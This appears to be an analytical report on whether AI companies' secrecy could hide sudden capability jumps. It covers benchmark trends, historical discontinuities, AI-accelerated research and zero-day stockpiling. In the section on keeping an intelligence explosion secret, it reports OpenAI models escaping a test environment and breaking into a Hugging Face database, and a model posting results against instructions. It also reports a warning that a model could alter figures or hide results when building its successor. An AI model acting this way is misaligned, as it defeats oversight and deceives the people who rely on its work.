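The leading American laboratories have clearly become more secretive about model training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design, data sources and training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3 to 6 each year, six months of progress multiplies it by 1.7 to 2.4, slightly more than the gain over the open-weight lag. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, had to leave out most of its best evidence.

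The release of model parameters has also slowed. According to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. It later moved from the open Llama series to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2. RedMonk finds that the reasons for delay have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial decisions. These are individual cases, and a yearly count of what each laboratory publishes would be better evidence.

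Companies are publishing less, but this hasn't yet made open-weight models lag far behind, probably because ideas still spread through the other channels. Several of these channels depend on the leader selling its best model, since rivals can't query or distil a model that is only used internally. Buck and Anders expect competition to keep companies releasing models quickly for now. They think releases could slow if one company got far enough ahead, and they suspect that there might be less gossip too.

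## How often does capability jump above its trend?

Even a large and long-lived secret produces a jump only if its reveal puts public capability well above where the earlier trend was heading. To check a release, fit a line to the scores that came before it and read off where that line would have been on the release date. Dividing the gap by the slope turns it into time:

excess in years = (new score − trend on that date) / progress per year

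AI Impacts measures jumps from the last record instead of from a fitted line. In its worked example, the record was 600 units five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new device that reaches 800 units makes 100 years of progress at that rate in five years, so it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

The smallest jump that AI Impacts counts is ten years of progress. At 14 ECI points a year, that would be 140 points, or seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Because AI moves so fast, it is more useful here to measure jumps in months and to check, as in the first section, whether a model scores above Epoch AI's 90% prediction band.

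### Narrow tests and broad indexes

A single test can leap while the underlying ability rises steadily. For its index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI assumes that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Take a test whose questions all have difficulty 150, with *a* at 0.5. A model with ability 145 scores 8%, and one with ability 155 scores 92%. At 14 points a year, the best models cross that range in under nine months, and anyone watching only this test sees years of failure followed by sudden success.

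A broad index dampens such leaps. If a model is five years ahead of trend on one of forty equally weighted tests and on trend for the rest, it is six weeks ahead on average. (The ECI doesn't weight its tests equally, so this is only an illustration.)

Whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep on the ECI, its mathematics index and METR's time horizon. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected.

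### The clearest jump on the ECI

According to Epoch AI, thirteen reasoning models set a new ECI record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. All thirteen fall inside the trend's prediction band. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the furthest ahead of the trend line, by about six weeks. Epoch AI fitted the band to these same models, which makes them more likely to fall inside it, but a large jump would still stand out.

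The result changes if o1 is compared with the older trend line, fitted to models that did not reason at length. That line rose about 6 points a year and had reached 134.3 when o1 came out with a score of 142.7. On this comparison, o1 was 16 months ahead of trend and well above the band's upper edge of about 139.

OpenAI's reasoning models are probably the best support for the argument that hidden progress causes sudden jumps, because OpenAI had known for more than a year that the method was promising. If it had sold weaker reasoning models during that time, the public would have seen some of the same rise in smaller steps. But releasing saved-up progress should cause a single jump, after which the old pace resumes. Public models instead kept improving more than twice as fast as before, long after competitors also had the method. Most of the change therefore seems to come from a better method,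 though secrecy affected when people first saw it.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts studied how common jumps are in other technologies. It began with around ninety suggested cases of discontinuous change and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. Another 53 produced jumps that were smaller, or that were uncertain because the underlying trend was irregular.

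About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These rates are loose upper limits for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might have jumped. Neither of their two finished AI cases, computer chess and image labelling, showed a ten-year jump. In image labelling, the 2012 neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

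*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the causes of the ten large jumps, though some are guesses. The last column adds whether a military developed the technology in secret.

| Event | What jumped | Likely reason | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Start of a century of pyramid building | No |
| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | One engineer's ambition | No |
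| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables | Speed of a short message | Cables replaced ships | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | Aircraft range finally matched the ocean's width | No |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | New theory of bridge design, very busy crossing | No |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | Germany wanted extreme range to frighten Parisians | Yes |
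| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | New physics and enormous spending | Yes |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | A missile has to fly very fast to go that far | Yes |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | New class of materials | No |

Grace does not list secrecy as a cause, and it is hard to see how secrecy could have created any of the three jumps marked "yes". Conventional explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. The jump would have been just as large if the United States had published every step of the Manhattan Project, although far fewer people would have been surprised.

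In the missile case, Grace points out that rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, so someone following both trends could have predicted a leap once rockets were fast enough to cross an ocean. A government that hides its rocket tests does not change the size of that leap, but makes it much harder to predict.

Grace also found that jumps are more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in overall performance. Trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, and all others had 0.7. This fits the difference between single AI tests and the ECI. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. The arrival of reasoning models follows the same pattern. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, people who see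 a jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards.

### Do hidden frontiers favour leaps?

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives a reason to think secrecy might affect the size of steps after all. It covers 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, including data-science contests, superconducting materials, Formula 1 lap times and 385 AI benchmarks. In all nine data sets, records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

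They explain this with a simple model in which a solution has many parts, each with its own score, and its performance is the weighted sum of those scores. With some fixed probability, an innovator starts over and draws random new scores for all the parts. Otherwise the innovator takes the best existing solution and tries random replacements for one part until one beats the old version. The innovator then moves on to a part that nobody has improved recently, so one record tends to be followed soon by others.

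The number of records grows roughly as *n* / ln *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. Going from a thousand attempts to a million therefore multiplies the number of records by about 500. It would grow a thousandfold if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, and would only double if every attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

Many people can refine the best solution in small steps if it is public, but if its owner hides it, outsiders have to refine something worse or try to beat it in one big leap without seeing it. Yin and Wang therefore predict that records will be more frequent in open settings and will depend more on leaps in closed ones.

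Yin and Wang tested how sharing solutions affects the frequency of records in a series of 19 programming contests. Early contests showed every solution to all competitors, while later ones hid solutions for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. This wasn't a true experiment, because different contests attract different people and the opening days of a contest differ from later ones. However, Yin and Wang also found that records became more frequent within single contests once the organisers revealed the solutions.

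The claim about leaps is only inferred, because the study counts how often someone breaks a record and doesn't compare the size of improvements in open and hidden phases. The model also assumes that complete redesigns vary more in quality than small refinements, so its larger leaps result partly from that assumption.

Applying the result to AI companies requires care, because a company can see its own best model. In closed data-science contests, current record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of doing so fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. An AI company with a strong hidden model could similarly improve it in many small steps, and outsiders would see a leap only because they missed those steps. Openness made the frontier advance more often in these contests, which is the half of the prediction that was tested. Publishing AI methods might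 therefore give the public smaller steps but less time to adjust to each one.

### Recent reveals

The table gives the excess over trend for four reveals, on the ECI and on narrower measures.

| Reveal | Ahead of trend on the ECI | Ahead of trend on a narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, announced December 2024 | About 1 month, at release in April 2025 | 10 months or 56 years, on ARC-AGI |
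| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 1 month, by an outside estimate | 4 to 7 months on Anthropic's index, 7 on cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 6 weeks | About 3 months, on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Mathematical results from unreleased models, 2026 | No public score | No earlier trend to extend |

### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in December 2024 that o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

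General language models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At that pace, o3's score came 56 years early. But programs built specially for ARC Prize's 2024 contest had raised the best score on a similar hidden set of puzzles from 33% to 55.5% that year, and compared with that trend, o3 was about ten months early. Neither comparison is obviously wrong, although the first extends a nearly flat line by decades.

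Secrecy explains little of this result. OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it, and o1 had introduced the approach to the public in September 2024. The company spent heavily on each puzzle and had trained o3 on most of the test's public training puzzles. When it released a different version of o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured 53% at the medium setting. Most of the jump therefore came from the reasoning method, the computing power used during the test, and the fact that earlier language models had barely begun to solve this test.

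### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it described "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The best-known measure of the leap comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and appears in the title of an essay, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic fitted a line with a break at Opus 4.6 and found that the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Two months at 4.28 times the earlier pace equal 8.6 months of progress.

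The figure depends heavily on where the break is placed. Moving it one model earlier, to Opus 4.5, makes the new slope only 1.86 times the old one. The essay's two scores, about 153 and 161, are estimates from Anthropic's chart, and the eight-point gap between them corresponds to only about six months. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* criticizes Anthropic for publishing the chart without a table of values, which leaves outsiders to estimate the numbers by eye. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos at 5.8 points above a line through its earlier models, or about five months at that line's slope.

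Small differences in these readings lead to large differences in later calculations. From the same index, the essay estimates that Mythos could complete 87-hour tasks half the time, while Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions an estimate of around 40 hours.

The jump mostly disappears on Epoch AI's scale. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos, which he has heard is slightly too high. The industry trend stood at 159.5 that week. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

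Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the industry trend when it came out. Anthropic's top score then rose 6 points in two months, to 161, compared with 2.4 points at the normal pace. Of the extra 3.6 points, 2.2 brought Anthropic level with the trend and 1.4 put it slightly ahead.

Todd thinks the most likely explanation for Mythos's jump is a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on Anthropic's old trend, as one would expect if Mythos's size caused the jump. A pure fluke is now less likely, because METR found that Anthropic's faster pace had lasted until October.

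Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, after interviewing the people involved. It withheld the details as sensitive. If this is right, Mythos is a case of method secrecy in which the hidden method caused part of the jump. Hiding the method made the jump bigger only if Anthropic had it long enough to have released something weaker with it first, and Anthropic hasn't published the dates needed to check this.

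Mythos was furthest ahead of trend in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos was 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an early internal version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

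The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Serious flaws reported at 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the heavily checked software library curl, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

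### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI scored Astra at 167 in September 2026, when the trend was at 165.3 and the upper edge of the band was at 170.8. OpenAI had already reached 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and it advanced from that model to Astra at almost exactly the normal pace. Progress looks faster if Astra is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks before Astra and which scored 161.1. That comparison gives five months of progress in two, about the same as the equivalent figure for Mythos, but it starts from a lower score than OpenAI had reached in April.

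ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, is a more striking example. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The best score had been 0.5% in March and 30% in late July. If scores had kept rising at that pace, they would have reached 62.7% about three months later than Astra did.

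On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, more than the gain since July. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. Plotting the higher score as the next point on the curve would make a change in test conditions look like a jump in the model's capability.

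OpenAI had warned in early August, about four weeks before the release, that Astra might reach its highest level of concern for cybersecurity. People who read that announcement knew a strong model was coming, although they couldn't test it. Astra was only six weeks ahead of the trend on the ECI, so any jump that secrecy could explain is small.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Nobody can say how many years ahead of trend these results were, because there was no earlier record of AI-written research mathematics from which to estimate a trend. The closest public measure is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set in September 2026. Anyone following that test would have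 known before the manuscripts appeared that public models were becoming very good at difficult mathematics.

Solving an open problem is also a threshold, like crossing an ocean. Aircraft improved for years without affecting the record for transatlantic travel, then beat the fastest ships by a factor of four once they could fly far enough. Similarly, a model that completes nine tenths of a proof adds nothing to the count of solved problems. OpenAI's models spent more than a year on open problems before solving important ones, so the count could have risen abruptly inside the company too.

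How much to trust the results depends on how people have checked them. Many of the manuscripts come with computer-checkable proofs in Lean, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. There is more reason to trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, because outsiders reported that they had formally checked it.

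Secrecy clearly affected the size of one step here. A model does not write 722 manuscripts in a day, so OpenAI turned weeks or months of output into a single event by publishing them together. If it had posted each result when the model finished it, mathematicians would have seen the work arrive gradually and could have started checking it earlier.

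## Could AI research done by AI make hidden progress larger?

In OpenAI's account of its pretraining, Pachocki writes that deep learning research could speed up as suddenly as the mathematical work of OpenAI's models did, and that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happened, a company that kept its advances secret for a few months would hide far more progress than the same delay has hidden so far.

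### Why the same delay hides more

A six-month lead at 15 ECI points a year amounts to 7.5 points. At 1.9 times that pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, it is about 14. The lead can grow this way without the company becoming more secretive, if it keeps its usual release schedule while its models make its researchers faster.

Outsiders would also underestimate the gap. Suppose the pace rose six months ago and the lead is six months. Every model the public has seen would predate the change, so even someone who knew the exact length of the lead would estimate the gap based on the old pace. They would put it at 7.5 points, about half its true size.

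The gains could also compound, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If six months of research produced what used to take five years, a company with a six-month lead would have a hidden gain of 75 points, almost four times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

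Compounding could stall if good ideas get harder to find, or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR reports no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Could a company keep an intelligence explosion secret?

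An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that their successors soon surpass humans in every important field. Some people worry that a company could go through one without telling anyone outside.

Selling their best models currently brings companies revenue, and a popular product helps them attract investors and staff. These incentives weaken once a model is more valuable for doing AI research than as a product. Disclosure also becomes riskier, because rivals might race harder, foreign spies might try to steal the model, and a worried government might stop the project or take it over. A government that wanted the system for national security might also insist on secrecy.

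AI research done by AI could also be easier to keep secret. A large research project normally employs many people who might change jobs or talk to a journalist. If a few scientists directed thousands of AI agents instead, far fewer people would know how fast the work was going. The company could monitor everything the agents wrote and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch employees' computers for signs of a leak, and tell each team only what it needed to know.

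But AI agents have not been very reliable at keeping information private so far. The OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub did so against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a second case, in which OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. A company would need much better control of its models before it could rely on them to keep a secret.

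Money is another obstacle. Nobody knows what an intelligence explosion would cost, but $10 billion to $100 billion is a reasonable middle guess. Investors usually want to see products and growing sales before funding something that large. A company could get around this by selling weaker models, or by giving a few rich clients, such as trading firms, limited access to a strong one. Private companies have financed projects of this size before, including the $54 billion Gorgon gas development in Australia, although its backers could estimate what the gas would sell for.

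Anthropic's share sale suggests that raising money can force a company to disclose more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing for the sale, in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

Close rivals would also limit the surprise, since their releases keep advancing the public frontier. They would limit it less if everyone sped up, because a rival four months behind would trail by 9.5 points at the faster pace, compared with 5 at the old one. They would limit it even less if the leader gave them no product to study or distil.

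Staff at AI companies still talk, as Buck's gossip and the employees who spoke to Axios show, but it is less clear whether anyone would believe them. A researcher who posted that the intelligence explosion had begun would sound like the many people who have exaggerated what AI can do. Model outputs, logs or a large body of internal correspondence would be more convincing, but an employee would have to know in advance what to collect and whom to give it to. If the whole process took only a few months, the warning might come too late to help much.

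Complete secrecy therefore seems somewhat unlikely, but it is plausible enough to be worrying because most of these obstacles get smaller as AI does more of the work. Partial secrecy is much easier. A company can admit that its research is speeding up while hiding how strong its newest model is and what is causing the speedup, and Anthropic already does some of this.

A small, closed project would also have fewer people to catch its mistakes. Transformer points out that a model helping to build its successor could alter figures or hide inconvenient results, and that small acts like these are very hard to notice in research because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If this happened, the company's own staff might not know how capable their systems were.

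### Has AI already sped up AI research?

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If the company is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. AI would account for about 5 of the 14 points that a six-month lead would hide. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share has probably grown since.

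*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Across the range from 1.1 to 2.9, a six-month lead would hide between 8 and 22 points. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the other companies have sped up less than Anthropic, or that Anthropic was partly catching up with them.

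Most of AI's contribution comes from helping human researchers. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role, but McCandlish says in the statement printed by ETV Bharat that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This limits secrecy for now, because the researchers directing the work can see how fast it is going.

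OpenAI gives automation less credit, attributing the 2026 fall in its log-perplexity "only in a smaller part to automation", although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because OpenAI is describing only pretraining, while METR's estimate covers everything that raises benchmark scores. That includes post-training, where software can often check the results and AI help may be easier to use. Outsiders can't check either attribution, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons and OpenAI's explanation is only a footnote.

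In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It also lowered its confidence in that judgement because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR compared this public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

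METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, anyone relying on the August report would have learned of the crossing months late. Anthropic's autumn system cards shortened that delay, but only for readers who noticed that the cards had superseded the risk report.

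### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. For example, if half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, doing the rest 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

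People also misjudge how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. With AI they took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly one and a half. An error of that size would reduce 12 to 8, so inferring a company's speedup from an individual's may be the bigger problem. The tools in the trial are now old, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to a real speedup with newer ones.

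The wording of a survey also matters. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the size of the staff survey, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one possible definition of fourfold productivity, which is precise but demanding: Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An employee who answers "four" in a poll may be thinking only of how quickly code gets written.

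Code output is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Direct tests of models are better. In one Anthropic test, each new model tries to make training code run faster, and the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. But this is one narrow task, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and appeared days after the company had filed to go public.

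Cotra takes the staff figure more seriously because she reaches a similar number by another route. If better methods supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, then for the overall pace to rise by a factor *A*, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

1 + (*A* − 1) / *s*

Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3 for a doubled pace, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, so output depends on the square root of each. If only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find.

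The table applies the same steps to other inputs, without that last allowance, and treats all of the acceleration as AI's doing.

| Overall pace | Earlier share of progress from methods | Methods must improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | One half | 1.8× as fast | 3× as fast |
| 1.9× | Two thirds | 2.4× | 5.5× |
| 1.9× | One half | 2.8× | 8× |
| 1.9× | One fifth | 5.5× | 30× |

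The last row uses the lower end of the 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues attributed to computing power. Because the answers range from 3 to 30, agreement with a poll result of 12 confirms very little. Cotra also calls her figure very uncertain. Her argument is more useful for showing that a modest change in a company's overall pace can require a very large change in how its researchers work.

### Signs of a secret acceleration

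Benchmark scores of public models would show a faster pace only after the internal lead had passed. Outsiders could also watch for faster discovery in other fields. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. Such records mostly reflect the effect of models that people can already use, because a company that wanted secrecy would not publish its best model's discoveries.

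Computing power is harder to conceal. Satellites can photograph data centres, but the images can't show whether the machines inside are answering customers or running research agents. An analyst would have to estimate how much computing power a company's customers use and check whether a large amount is left over. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and an outsider's estimate of customer demand could easily be wrong by more than that. An outsider would notice internal research only once it used a substantial part of the company's capacity.

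Staffing changes might give an earlier hint, for example if a company stopped hiring junior researchers or moved many of them to other work while its spending on computers kept rising. Executives could explain this as ordinary cost-cutting, but it would be more suspicious if the company also stopped releasing stronger models without explanation. Even then, an outsider would need test results or testimony from inside the company to distinguish a secret acceleration from a failed training run, and the quarterly reports on internal use that California requires are not public.

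## What does the stockpiling of secret software flaws show about hiding AI capabilities?

Intelligence agencies have hidden dangerous technical knowledge for decades, and researchers have measured how long some of it stays secret. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. Someone who finds one can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a computer. Agencies value zero-days because these exploits work even against a target who installs every update.

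An agency that finds a zero-day can keep it secret or tell the software's maker, who can then write a patch. The patch protects everyone who installs it, including the agency's targets, so the agency gradually loses the ability to use the flaw against them. If the agency says nothing, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against the agency's own citizens. The case for keeping a zero-day secret therefore depends heavily on how likely others are to find it, as does the case for hiding a dangerous AI capability.

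### How the US government decides

The US government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 to decide whether to keep software flaws secret or disclose them. According to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an agency that finds a zero-day describes it to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it. Other agencies, including the CIA, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, have five working days to say how either choice would affect them. If they can't agree, they vote. If the decision is to disclose, the agency must do so within seven working days. Flaws that stay secret come up for review every year, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign spies are using them.

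The early record is poor. Until 2013 the NSA was the only agency that reviewed the software flaws it held, and it did so internally. The government kept the review process secret until 2014. A revised charter published by the White House in November 2017 says that disclosing flaws is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

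Officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The only yearly figures so far are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. If the other 29 were 90% of the flaws it reviewed for the first time, it kept about three. That number would exclude flaws that skip the review, such as those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign partner under certain agreements.

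### Two studies of rediscovery

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private group's records of 207 exploits written between 2002 and 2016. They think the collection resembles what a capable government might hold. They calculated how much of the remaining stock outsiders had found and made public over different periods. The share was 5.76% in the median year, 0.87% over 90 days, and about 40% over all 14 years.

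*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used software makers' own records of reported flaws. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical in severity, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that websites use for encryption. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

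Those figures come from a corrected version. The first version, from July 2017, gave 15–20%, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* contrasted with RAND's 6%. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) announced in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had found two mistakes. Some of the Chrome "rediscoveries" were duplicates that Google's testing software had filed automatically, or repeat reports from the same person. Herr and colleagues had also suggested in the July abstract that rediscovery of the NSA's flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that estimate from the revision because nobody outside the government knows how the flaws it holds differ from ordinary ones.

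If a fraction *r* of secrets comes out each year, the share that survives *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 75% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected total | 51% |
| 13.5% | Implied by Ablon and Bogart's average lifetime | 48% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of the first version | 44% |
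| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 29% |

The 75% figure is probably too high even for RAND's own data. In a separate survival analysis, Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average and that half are gone after 5.07 years. With a constant risk, which they assume in calculating the average, a mean life of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly rate of

1 − e^(−1/6.9) = 13.5%

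This is more than twice the 5.7% that people usually quote from the same study. The 5.7% is a median, so it doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were, and the yearly rates varied a lot. The yearly stock also included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code, both of which the survival analysis left out. The survival analysis is the better guide to how long a secret lasts, and it implies that about half of these secrets would survive five years.

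The two studies' yearly figures then look close, but their figures for the first few months differ. After three months, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with less than 1% of the flaws in RAND's stock.

Much of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. The private group chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and it may have searched differently from people who report flaws for a reward. The Chrome and Android records contain whatever anyone reported, and Google and many others were searching the same code with similar tools. Some of those flaws were probably easy to find. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which suggests that easy flaws are rediscovered quickly and the rest take much longer. Compounding 12.7% over five years is therefore doubtful.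 The records must also miss some later rediscoveries, because nobody gains much by reporting a flaw again once its patch is public.

Neither study measures how often foreign agencies find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND counts flaws that became public, while critics of stockpiling worry about these secret discoveries. The best evidence from a real government stockpile covers only five serious flaws, from a set of leaked NSA tools. Herr and colleagues note that only one of the five had already been found in use elsewhere and patched.

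People in the exploit trade also disagree with RAND's estimates of how long exploits last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the security company Exodus, put the average lifetime at about one year and the maximum at three. Exploits that the group RAND studied had bought from outsiders lasted only about 1.4 years, though there were just a handful.

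### EternalBlue and WannaCry

A thief can expose a whole collection of secret flaws at once, whereas rediscovery usually exposes them one at a time. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, its exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA. The agency then warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

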